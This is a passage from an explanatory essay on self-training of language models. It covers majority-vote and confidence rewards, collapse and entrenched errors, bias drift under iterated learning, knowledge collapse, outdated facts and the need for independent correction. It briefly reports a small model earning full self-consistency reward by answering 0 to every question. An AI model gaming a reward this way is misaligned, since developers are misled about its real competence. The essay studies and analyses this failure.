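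Labels that change along with the model seem to be an important part of the problem. When Shafayat and colleagues collected majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answers 0 to everything gets little reward when it is scored against labels the original model produced before training. However, fixed labels may have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but moved the model much less in the direction that true answers would have.

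Accuracy also rises and then falls with rewards other than majority voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared a range of rewards that a model can derive from its own output, including several measures of confidence, and found this pattern with every one. The timing depended more on what the model knew at the start than on engineering choices. They argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making answers that were already likely even more likely. This helps when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, and does great harm when they don't.

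Small training sets are an exception. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and saw no collapse. The model soon gave consistent answers to nearly every problem. This kind of training compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so once all the answers to a question agreed, there was nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, and giving the same answer to every question is an easy way to remove that variation.

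### How accuracy can rise while errors become fixed

Collapse to a single answer is the extreme case. Errors can also become stronger while overall accuracy is improving.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions. On 70 percent of them it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and on the other 30 percent it gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54.$$

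The developer samples many answers to each question and trains the model on the majority answer, which is right for 70 percent of the questions and wrong for the other 30 percent. For simplicity, suppose that each round of training doubles the odds that the model gives the majority answer and that training on one question has no effect on the others.

| Rounds of training | Accuracy where the majority is right | Accuracy where the majority is wrong | Overall accuracy |
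|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A developer who tracks only the last column will consider the training a success, even though the model is losing the ability to answer the other 30 percent of questions. At the start, 16 attempts at one of these questions would almost certainly include a correct answer. That chance falls to 28 percent after five rounds and to about 1 percent after ten. If the developer then obtained an answer key and started rewarding correct answers, the model would produce hardly any for these questions.

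The errors can't be detected from the votes alone, because the share of answers that agree with the majority rises from 60 to 98 percent in five rounds for both groups of questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes the general point that a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one, and that the two usually can't be told apart without outside supervision.

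Collecting more votes does not help either. Wang and colleagues separate the errors that arise because a small number of votes may miss the answer the model usually gives from those that arise because the usual answer is wrong. For yes/no questions, let $m$ be the number of votes and let $\gamma$ measure how far the model's chance of being right is from one half. If that chance is at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, then

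$$P(\text{wrong label}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2},$$

and if it is at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, then

$$P(\text{wrong label}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

Extra votes make the label more likely to be right on the easier questions and more likely to be wrong on the harder ones. In the example, a majority of 15 answers gives the right label 79 percent of the time on the easier questions and 21 percent of the time on the harder ones. With 101 answers, the figures are about 98 and 2 percent.

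The ceiling of 70 percent is the share of questions on which the model favored the correct answer before training. If that share were 30 percent, the same procedure would lower accuracy from 46 to 30 percent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that rewarding the model's most probable answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is correct. The risk of reinforcing a wrong answer is lower for questions with many possible answers than for yes/no questions, because a correct answer can win with well under half of the votes if the rest are split among several wrong ones.

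### Can training on other questions correct an error?

In a neural network, unlike in the example, training on one question also changes the model's outputs on others, because all the questions share the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that at practical batch sizes (the number of questions in one training step), a question's own label contributed less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions.

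A wrong label matters mainly when it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. Errors that push in unrelated directions add up like a random walk, so their total grows with the square root of the number of questions. The useful part of the training signal points the same way on many questions, so it grows in proportion to their number. In a large enough batch, it outweighs the unrelated errors even if they are frequent. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the useful signal, so a larger batch does not remove them.

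Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels and measured how closely the resulting update pointed in the original direction, with 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for none. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random left alignment at about 1, but flipping the same share according to answer length reduced it to 0.29. When the length rule flipped 31 percent, alignment became slightly negative, so training would have moved the model the wrong way. In the five models they examined, the errors of majority voting looked like the random flips.

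They also followed 134 of the hardest test problems while training Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority answers. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as one would expect from drawing a new set of answers. Training can therefore correct some wrong majorities, which the yes/no example assumes cannot happen. Most of the 66 stayed wrong, though, and training on true labels was much better at correcting them. Over all 500 test problems, the majority answer's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with training on majority answers and to 84.5 percent with training on true labels.

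These results come from an earlier stage of training than the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, so the two don't necessarily conflict. They cover 20 steps of 256 questions, or about 5,000 questions, whereas accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions, or about 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and settings also differed, so the comparison is rough. Errors that are unrelated at first could still come to share a direction later, as they have when a model answers 0 to every question. Over the nine steps in which Wilson and colleagues examined how errors accumulate, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would in a random walk.

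### Confident mistakes

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists the "self-confirming loop" first among the ways self-evaluation fails. When a model judges its own answers, it tends to misjudge the ones it got wrong. The survey bases its explanation on *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that rewards tied to a model's confidence are largest for its most confident mistakes.

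For example, suppose seven of a model's ten answers are the same wrong answer, two are right, and one is a different wrong answer. Majority voting rewards the seven wrong answers and withholds the reward from the two right ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If only four answers had agreed on the mistake, with two right and the rest spread among other wrong answers, six rewards would be wrong. When the majority is right, all ten rewards are right.

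The kind of reward error matters as well as the amount. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, Tan and colleagues added errors to the true rewards while holding the total amount of error constant. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems with rewards from different sources, and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems solved in at least one of the eight.

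| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Model's own confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Model as its own judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Majority voting produced the same pattern as the yes/no example. Average accuracy improved, but the model became less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. Training on true answers improved average accuracy more, without this decline.

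In the row for the share of answers, each answer's reward is the fraction of attempts that agree with it, so a right answer in the minority still gets some reward. Tan and colleagues proved that this reward has a smaller total error than all-or-nothing voting when the majority is wrong and the right answer comes second. Yet it led to a worse model, so a smaller error in the reward does not guarantee better training.

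Letting the model judge its own answers did by far the most harm, cutting average accuracy to about half of what it had been before training. A judge can also go wrong when it is the only model being trained. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) report such a case in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, from their own work on testing whether models follow instructions. They trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what criteria a reply should meet, and then to decide whether the reply met them. Each version of the judge trained on the previous version's output, with no outside standard. The replies being judged stayed the same, but each version accepted fewer of them, until the judge was rejecting nearly all of them.

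The judge's criticisms looked plausible at every step, so Li and colleagues consider this kind of drift undetectable from inside the loop. A modest bias would be enough. If each version rejected a tenth of what the last one had accepted, fewer than half of the replies accepted at the start would survive seven versions. Li and colleagues describe the case in a single paragraph without figures, so it is better treated as an anecdote. It does show that a model's judgement of its own work can become too harsh, whereas the rewards that Tan and colleagues studied became too generous over time.

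### Drift towards the learner's own bias

A bias can also grow when nobody selects anything. Researchers who study the evolution of language have long examined iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous person's speech and then speaks it to the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts a theorem about such chains that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. The theorem concerns Bayesian learners, who start with a prior (how probable they consider each hypothesis before seeing any data) and update it by the rules of probability. In a long enough chain, the learners' beliefs come to reflect their prior, and the data that started the chain no longer matter.

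Suppose each baker in a line trains the next. Every baker has either the long habit, kneading for a long time on 90 percent of days, or the short habit, doing so on 10 percent. Every apprentice starts out believing there is a 0.8 probability that the master has the long habit. The apprentice watches the master make one loaf, updates this belief, picks a habit at random according to the updated probabilities, and keeps it.

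Let the founder have the short habit. If the first apprentice sees a short kneading, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{long habit} \mid \text{short kneading}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

If the founder kneads for a long time that day, the same rule gives about 0.97. The chance that the apprentice adopts the long habit is then $0.9 \times 0.31 + 0.1 \times 0.97$, or about 37 percent. The chance rises to 57 percent for the second apprentice and 68 percent for the third. By the tenth, it is within a fraction of a point of 80 percent, which is the prior. It would also have settled at 80 percent if the founder had started with the long habit.

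Each apprentice applies the same prior to evidence that already reflects the previous apprentice's prior, so the bias grows even though none of them reasons badly.

More data per generation slows the process but does not change where it ends. If each apprentice watches five loaves instead of one, the chance of the long habit is only 27 percent after ten apprentices and 70 percent after fifty, but it still approaches 80 percent. The endpoint depends, however, on how learners choose among hypotheses. If every apprentice who saw one loaf adopted the more probable habit, the chance would settle at 50 percent.

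How quickly the original information disappears depends on the number of hypotheses and the amount of data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution in which learners choose among $n$ possible languages and each sees a fixed amount of data. Learners in the chain stop learning anything new after on the order of $\log n \, \log\log n$ rounds. Squaring $n$ only a little more than doubles this number.

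Bias and chance can both affect the same chain. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a model by Reali and Griffiths in which Bayesian learners estimate how common a word or grammatical form is from $N$ examples. The form's share drifts at random, as in the frequency table, but the learners' prior also shifts it. A learner whose prior still gives a lost form some probability can bring it back, as the pretrained weights apparently did for rare words in Le's experiment. The same weights can bring back a form that the training data had correctly ruled out.

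Ren and co-authors extended the theorem to language models in 2024. According to Guo and colleagues, Ren's team proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a model's prior if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) also credits Ren and co-authors with showing that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases.

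The theorem assumes Bayesian learners, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are still far from ideal ones. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights as in-context learning does not, fits the theorem even less well, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established when it behaves like Bayesian inference. They call the match between self-training and iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

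### Ten generations of language

Guo and colleagues tested the correspondence with two 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. In every generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations from short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on them. Each fine-tuning run started from the original pretrained weights, as in Le's restarting chains, so every learner had the same starting bias. They ran each condition five times.

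The clearest example of a strengthening bias was in verbs. Guo and colleagues tracked the past forms of 200 English verbs and found that the share of regular forms, such as "walked", in LLaMA-2's text rose in every generation they reported, from 0.62 to 0.87. By generation 3, the model had started to replace rare irregular forms such as "wrung" with errors such as "wringed", while very common ones such as "went" mostly survived to the end. The trend was the same in German and Turkish. The models replaced rare forms with ones that follow the general rule, whereas losing a rare word by chance would only leave a gap.

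Guo and colleagues' main test measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Sentences about one person handing something to another, for example, tend to put the giver first, then the verb, the object and the recipient. The researchers calculated the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in structure across many pairs of sentences. For LLaMA-2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. In a separate test, the model had to interpret new combinations of familiar words, and its accuracy also rose, from 0.34 to 0.39, before falling to 0.21.

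Steady amplification of bias, as in the theorem of Ren and co-authors, does not predict a rise followed by a fall. Guo and colleagues explain this pattern with an idea from research on human language. A language has to be easy to learn, but it also has to let people express different things. A language with one word for everything would be very easy to learn but useless for communication. In their account, simplification first makes the text more systematic by removing exceptions, and later removes distinctions needed to convey meaning.

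The early rise might have come from cleaning up untidy web text. To check, the researchers ran another chain that started from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality began higher, at 0.52, rose slightly to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended close together despite starting far apart, as one would expect if the learner's bias had replaced the original data.

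They also compared three ways of choosing the next training set. One kept all the generated passages, one kept a random 70 percent, and one kept the 70 percent that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated best. The ratings were based on whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. After ten generations, compositionality was 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Discarding text at random made no real difference, so the improvement came from choosing which text to discard. LLaMA-2-13B was not the model being trained, so it gave this chain a source of correction that the other two lacked. A check with an evaluator from a different model family supported the result.

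The experiment does not show how much of the drift came from the models' own bias. Guo and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and at each step they excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 5 percent of the probability. Both settings favour common forms, so they would push text towards regular verbs even if the models had no bias of their own. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moved the peak in compositionality from generation 4 to generation 2. This fits the theory, in which a narrower channel between generations speeds up the drift, but bias from the sampling settings could also explain it.

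With the quality filter, the share of regular verb forms still rose from 0.62 to 0.71, though this was a much smaller increase than without it. The filter probably didn't prevent the rise because it tested whether a passage was usable, and a reader can still answer questions about a passage that says "wringed" instead of "wrung".

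## What does it mean for a model to lose touch with reality?

A model's text may stay clear and fluent while its claims stop matching the facts, because a reader can understand a false sentence as easily as one that says "wringed" instead of "wrung".

People who say a model has lost touch with reality, or lost its grounding, may mean any of three things. The model's statements may become false, as when a recipe calls for a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon. They may become outdated. Or the model may become closed to correction, so that nothing outside it would remove a mistake if there were one.

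Unlike falsehood and staleness, which are faults in particular statements, being closed to correction is a fault in how developers train the model. It can exist even when every statement is true. Suppose all the bread recipes are right and every model copies its predecessor perfectly, but nobody bakes the bread and no new recipes arrive. The output contains no errors until the mill starts selling a drier flour that needs more water. Every later model will then keep giving the old amount, because nothing about the new flour reaches the training data.

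### The older question of what symbols mean

In AI and philosophy, "grounding" often refers to a different problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, and not just a meaning for the people who read them. He compared a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work it out, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way. He suggested tying the simplest symbols to the senses. A system would learn which features of its sensory input distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would be the name of that category.

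Language models have revived the problem, since many of them learn from text alone. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that text is ungrounded too, because many words get their meaning from our experience of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters for meaning is reference, the connection between a word such as "Paris" and the city itself. They think some language models may have this connection, particularly those tuned with human feedback, and that a model can have it without a camera or a body.

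A sentence must mean something before it can be false or out of date. The statement that the caraway rye comes from the coast can be false only because "caraway rye" refers to a particular bread. A robot whose words are connected to its senses, as Harnad proposed, could still store the wrong origin for the bread or an old price. So solving the symbol grounding problem would not keep a model's statements true or current, or guarantee that anything could correct them.

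Another of the five uses is what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, the link between words and information stored in a knowledge base. This seems closer to corrective influence, but a knowledge base can correct a model only if its contents come from a source other than the model. If a developer fills it with the model's own answers, looking them up only repeats them.

### Statements that become false

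*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's factual accuracy can decline while its writing stays fluent. The researchers used the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small instruction-following model from Google. The training data came from 8,000 Wikipedia passages. In each generation, they replaced 25, 50 or 100 percent of these with 64-token continuations written by the previous model, then fine-tuned for half a pass through the resulting data.

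After each generation, the model answered 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. The subjects were global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history.

Keisha and colleagues divide the decline into three stages. In the first, knowledge preservation, the model answers accurately and in the required form. In knowledge collapse, the answers still have the right form but more of them are wrong. In instruction-following collapse, the model no longer does what the prompt asks, accuracy drops to 28 percent or less (guessing would give 25 percent), and the text becomes incoherent.

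When 25 percent of the training data was synthetic, well-formed wrong answers began to dominate only in the later generations. At 50 percent this happened around the middle of the run, and at 100 percent it happened early and was followed by incoherence.

One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was what the Spaniards wanted in America. In the chain with 50 percent synthetic text, the original model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 4, the model answered that they wanted to escape oppression at home, with a probability of 0.93, and it gave the same wrong answer in generation 12. A reader could not have detected the error from the form of the answer or the model's confidence. In the chain with 100 percent synthetic text, generation 6 produced a phrase about the "Holy Church of the Holy Cross", which was clearly not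 an answer to the question.

Automatic scores can miss this kind of failure. One measure used a second model to estimate whether the correct answer implied the response. This score rose late in the chain of models trained only on synthetic text, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

A model can give a wrong answer without having lost the fact. Keisha and colleagues asked US history questions in three formats, using the chain with 50 percent synthetic text. Averaged over ten generations, accuracy was 72 percent when the prompt asked for a short answer and listed the options without letters, 58 percent with lettered options, and 41 percent when the prompt also contained solved examples. A model that can answer in one format but not in another still holds some of the information, so part of the decline is a failure to use it.

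The researchers also ran the loop on passages chosen for their relevance to world religions and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell about 15 times more slowly than with general passages. Over fifteen generations, these rates amount to a loss of less than 1 question in 100 with the religion passages and about 13 in 100 with the general ones. The gap is substantial, but the slower rate is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio.

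The whole experiment calls for caution. It tested one small model, and with 100 questions per subject, a measured accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Every run included some synthetic data, so we cannot tell how much accuracy would have fallen just from repeatedly fine-tuning an instruction-following model on fragments of Wikipedia.

The paper is also inconsistent about its main variable, $\alpha$, which the main text defines as the synthetic share of the training data and one appendix passage defines as the real share. The main text is almost certainly right, since under the other definition the chain that ended in gibberish would have trained entirely on human text. It is harder to explain why Generation 0, which should be the same unmodified model in every chain, answers the Cortés example correctly in two chains and wrongly in the third. The experiment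 shows that a model can pass through a phase of fluent, confident error, but it is a poor guide to how quickly other models would do so.

### Statements that go out of date

Copying can mislead even when every copy is perfect. Rogers (1988) explored this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. A snerdwump can learn for itself how to behave, which takes some effort, or copy a member of the previous generation.

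The same thing can happen to bakers. Suppose a baker gets a payoff of 1 for using the right amount of water and 0 for using the wrong amount. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the mill changes its flour, which makes the old amount of water wrong. A baker can test the flour, which always reveals the right amount but lowers the payoff by 0.3, to 0.7. Or the baker can copy the amount a randomly chosen baker used last year, which doesn't lower the payoff.

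While nearly everyone tests, a copier is right 90 percent of the time, so copying is worth 0.9 and more bakers start to do it. As copying spreads, copiers more often imitate other copiers, whose information may be many years old. Once 74 percent of the bakers copy, a copier is right only 70 percent of the time. Copying is then worth 0.7, the same as testing, and it stops spreading.

Every baker now averages 0.7, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This is Rogers' paradox, in which an easier way of learning spreads because it benefits those who adopt it, yet in the end leaves the population no better off. If all the bakers copied, nobody would be checking the flour, and their information would eventually become useless.

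Le applied this idea to chains of language models and combined it with the loss of information through imperfect copying. Take a large set of facts, and let $q_t$ be the share that generation $t$ has right. Fresh human text supplies a given fact to the next generation with probability $\varphi$. If it does not, the fact has to come through the synthetic text. For that to work, the previous generation must have had the fact right, the copy must preserve it (probability $\sigma$), and the fact must not have changed in the meantime (probability $1-u$). Together these give

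$$q_{t+1} = \varphi + (1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t.$$

Over many generations the share settles at the level where $q_{t+1}$ equals $q_t$:

$$q^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}.$$

Suppose fresh text supplies 30 percent of the facts, so $\varphi = 0.3$. In a world where nothing changes ($u = 0$) but each copy loses a tenth of the facts ($\sigma = 0.9$), the model ends up with

$$q^* = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.81.$$

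If copying is perfect ($\sigma = 1$) but a tenth of the facts change in every generation ($u = 0.1$), the arithmetic is the same and the model again has 81 percent of the facts right. Measuring only accuracy would not distinguish the two cases. But in the unchanging world the model has lost the other 19 percent of the facts and can only guess, whereas in the changing world it gives answers that used to be correct.

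Le tracks the outdated share, $z_t$, with a second equation:

$$z_{t+1} = (1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(u\,q_t + z_t).$$

Answers become outdated when facts change, and they persist until fresh text replaces them or they are lost in copying. In the changing world of the example, $z_t$ settles at 0.19, and every wrong answer is an outdated one. More faithful copying would reduce errors in the unchanging world, but copying is already perfect here, so the model would need fresh text that covers more of the facts.

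### People who move house

Le tested the equations on the 2,000 invented people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities. The human text gave each person's current home in one of 16 sentence patterns, mentioning some people hundreds of times per training set and others about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability $u$.

After training, Le checked which of the 50 cities each OPT-125m model gave the highest probability for each person. Le counted an answer as outdated if it was a city where the person had lived in an earlier generation but no longer did. The table gives averages over generations 6 to 10. The restarting chains went back to the pretrained weights in every generation. Both they and the inheriting chains trained on 30 percent fresh text.

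| Chance of moving | Restarting, correct | Restarting, outdated | Inheriting, correct | Inheriting, outdated | Only fresh text, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Even when nobody moved, so no answer was outdated, the restarting chains got 81 percent of the cities wrong. The test always takes the most probable city, so a model that has lost a fact gives a false answer instead of leaving a blank.

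Models gave more outdated answers when people moved more often, although the share never exceeded 3 percent in chains trained only on fresh text. Some outdated answers are probably coincidences. At the highest rate of moving, a person has moved about three times by the generations in the table, so a random wrong guess would name a former home about 6 percent of the time. Guessing could explain most of the 8 percent in the restarting chains but less than a quarter of the 21 percent in the chains that inherit their weights, so the inheriting chains provide the clearest evidence of staleness.

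Le's equations, however, describe the inheriting chains poorly, because in those chains facts also persist in the weights, where fresh text can overwrite them directly. The equations do better for restarting chains. Le estimated $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ from the chains in which nobody moved, then used them unchanged to predict the results for the other rates of moving. For people mentioned a few times per training set, the average error was 2.3 percentage points for correct answers and 1.5 points for outdated ones. The method failed for the 200 people mentioned most often. Accuracy on questions about them barely fell when nobody moved, so Le could not estimate $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ separately.

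A changing world does not always make old text false. In another experiment, Le trained trigram models on a window of 3,000 sentences that slid through the books by Darwin and Melville, so new words kept entering and old ones kept leaving. When the window stood still, training sets with 30 percent fresh text contained 81 percent as many of its rare words as entirely fresh text would have. That fell to 70 percent when the window moved to entirely new sentences every generation. The copied text lacked the new words, but it did not contradict them. Text becomes stale only when it states facts that change, such as addresses, prices and the names of office-holders. Le therefore predicts that, as synthetic text accumulates, models will get worse first in subjects where the facts change quickly.

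### Closed to correction

Le's equations also show that a model can be closed to correction without being wrong. If there is no fresh text ($\varphi = 0$), copying is perfect ($\sigma = 1$) and the world does not change ($u = 0$), the share of correct facts stays constant. So if the first model has every fact right, all its successors do too.

The lack of correction matters only when there are errors to correct. Suppose a few people move once, making their old addresses outdated. If fresh text supplies 30 percent of the facts in each generation, it replaces 30 percent of the remaining outdated addresses each time, and about half are gone after two generations. Without fresh text, they all remain.

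To find out whether a model is closed to correction, a researcher could introduce an error and see how long it persists. Checking the model's existing statements cannot reveal this, because it doesn't show what would happen if one were wrong. Le's experiment in effect introduces such errors to test one source of correction, fresh text, since each move makes a true address false and only fresh text can correct it.

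Zenil and colleagues use "epistemic openness" to mean that a model remains subject to non-circular correction. Fresh text is one source of such correction, and a proof checker is another. A proof checker adds no examples of its own, so its influence can't be measured as a share of the training set. When a source does add examples, their share can shrink towards zero without the model becoming closed, provided their cumulative influence is large enough.

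Without any such correction, a model's score may rise only because it agrees with itself more, as when the small Qwen model earned full rewards by answering 0. Zenil and colleagues contrast this with science and engineering, which can be reliable even when some proposals are unsound, because a measurement, a failed replication or a contradiction can overturn a proposal. An AI system would not have to reproduce human institutions, but it would need some way for its current model to be proved wrong. Generative models have made it easy to propose proofs, programs and molecules, so the harder task is increasingly to determine which proposals survive a test.

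Keeping a model in touch with reality is easiest where the test is fixed, as in chess. A system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent patterns are artefacts of the measurement, so it helps create the tests that are supposed to correct it. The more of this work the system takes over, the greater the risk that it will adjust its standards to suit its own hypotheses. A model can also be subject to outside correction in some areas but not others. For example, a developer can run the programs it writes, while nothing checks what it writes about medieval history.

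This argument is a reason to examine where a model's corrections come from, but it does not establish how fast a closed model would go wrong. In Le's equations, the rate depends on how faithful the copying is and how quickly the world changes.

### When people rely on the model

New human text can correct a model only if the people who write it have found something out for themselves. If they just write down the model's answers, the text adds no independent information, even though humans wrote it.

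In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI system to a simulation of Rogers' paradox. A thousand simulated people could learn for themselves, copy one another or copy the AI, which learned from the whole population in every round. Learning for oneself carried a penalty and sometimes failed, while copying carried no penalty. In the long run, about 58 percent of the people behaved in the way that suited their environment, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. Penalizing copying other people more than copying the AI did not change the result.

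Le derived a similar result for the model's accuracy. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, finding it independently costs 0.3, and asking the model costs nothing. People who find the answer independently end up with 0.7, so others prefer the model as long as it is right more than 70 percent of the time. As more people ask the model, less new information reaches the next training set, and the model's accuracy falls to 70 percent. In general, if finding the answer costs $c$, accuracy settles at $1-c$, and improving the model's architecture does not raise it.

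This result depends on learning for oneself taking everyone the same effort. When Le let the effort vary between people, from 0 to 0.6, those who found it hardest to learn for themselves did benefit from the model, and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. People can also avoid the paradox if checking answers takes little effort. If the effort of checking is set at 0.05, and those who check find out for themselves whenever the model is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93 percent. Le has not tested any of these predictions on real users.

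Some researchers are concerned more with the public's knowledge than with the model's. Keisha and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" for a decline in a model's factual accuracy. Peterson's earlier *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) uses the term for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they consider worth looking for. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* also concerns public knowledge. In its economic model, people's efforts to learn about their own circumstances add to what their community knows, and AI recommendations can replace those efforts.

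Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution with wide tails. In each round, 25 people can each buy a sample from the whole distribution, buy a cheaper AI-generated sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from the middle of the distribution, within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more from a sample that brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out neglected information if they notice its value. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes current public knowledge to be the whole truth.

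Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. It was 0.22 when AI samples were 20 percent cheaper, which Peterson describes as 2.3 times further from the truth. When they were 50 percent cheaper, the reported distance was 0.40. Peterson describes this as 3.2 times the baseline, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

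In Peterson's model, people end up "further from the truth" because the AI samples leave out part of it, not because any sample is false. The size of the effect depends on how much the samples leave out. Limiting them to within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean excludes more than 40 percent of the distribution, which is a severe assumption about AI-generated text. When Peterson set the limit at two standard deviations, the effect was minimal.

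People could partly protect themselves by quickly learning which kind of sample was more valuable. Without new generations, the tails of public knowledge became thinner, but the loss did not keep growing. Peterson notes that these generations need not be human, because the same narrowing could happen quickly if someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited Wikipedia pages.

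## Can a model's own output count as evidence?

A person who checks a claim against an AI summary, an AI-written article and an AI-edited encyclopedia page may find it in all three and still have only one source for it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared this kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

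Wittgenstein considered someone who tries to check their memory of a train's departure time by picturing a page of the timetable. He denied that this confirms anything unless the mental picture can also be tested. A printed timetable can confirm the time because its contents don't depend on what the person remembers. In Wittgenstein's words, "justification consists in appealing to something independent". His next remark points out that you can look at a clock to find out the time, but you can also move its hand until the position strikes you as right. Training a model to agree with its own majority answer is a lot like moving the clock's hand until it looks right.

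Extra copies of the newspaper can help a reader catch a smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8 in one copy, but they all repeat the reporter's mistakes.

### A gauge that certifies itself

Philosophers have debated a more detailed version of this puzzle, called the bootstrapping problem. *Tell Me You Love Me* (Titelbaum, 2010) describes an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

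Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. One morning the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Under reliabilism, her belief is justified because the gauge is reliable. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she concludes that it was right that morning. She repeats this every day for weeks without ever looking in the tank, decides that the gauge has a perfect record, and infers that it is reliable.

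Titelbaum calls this kind of investigation "no-lose", because Roxanne knows how it will turn out before she starts. Suppose she begins by thinking the gauge is equally likely to work or to be broken, and that a broken gauge points to one of four marks at random. The gauge will match her belief about the tank every time, whether or not it works, because she got the belief from the gauge. However many matches she records, the probability that the gauge works stays at one half.

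If she used a dipstick instead, a broken gauge would match it only a quarter of the time. After three matches in a row, the probability that the gauge works would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1/4)^3} \approx 0.98.$$

A developer who has a model write an answer key and then grades the model against it has no independent check on whether the model's answers are correct.

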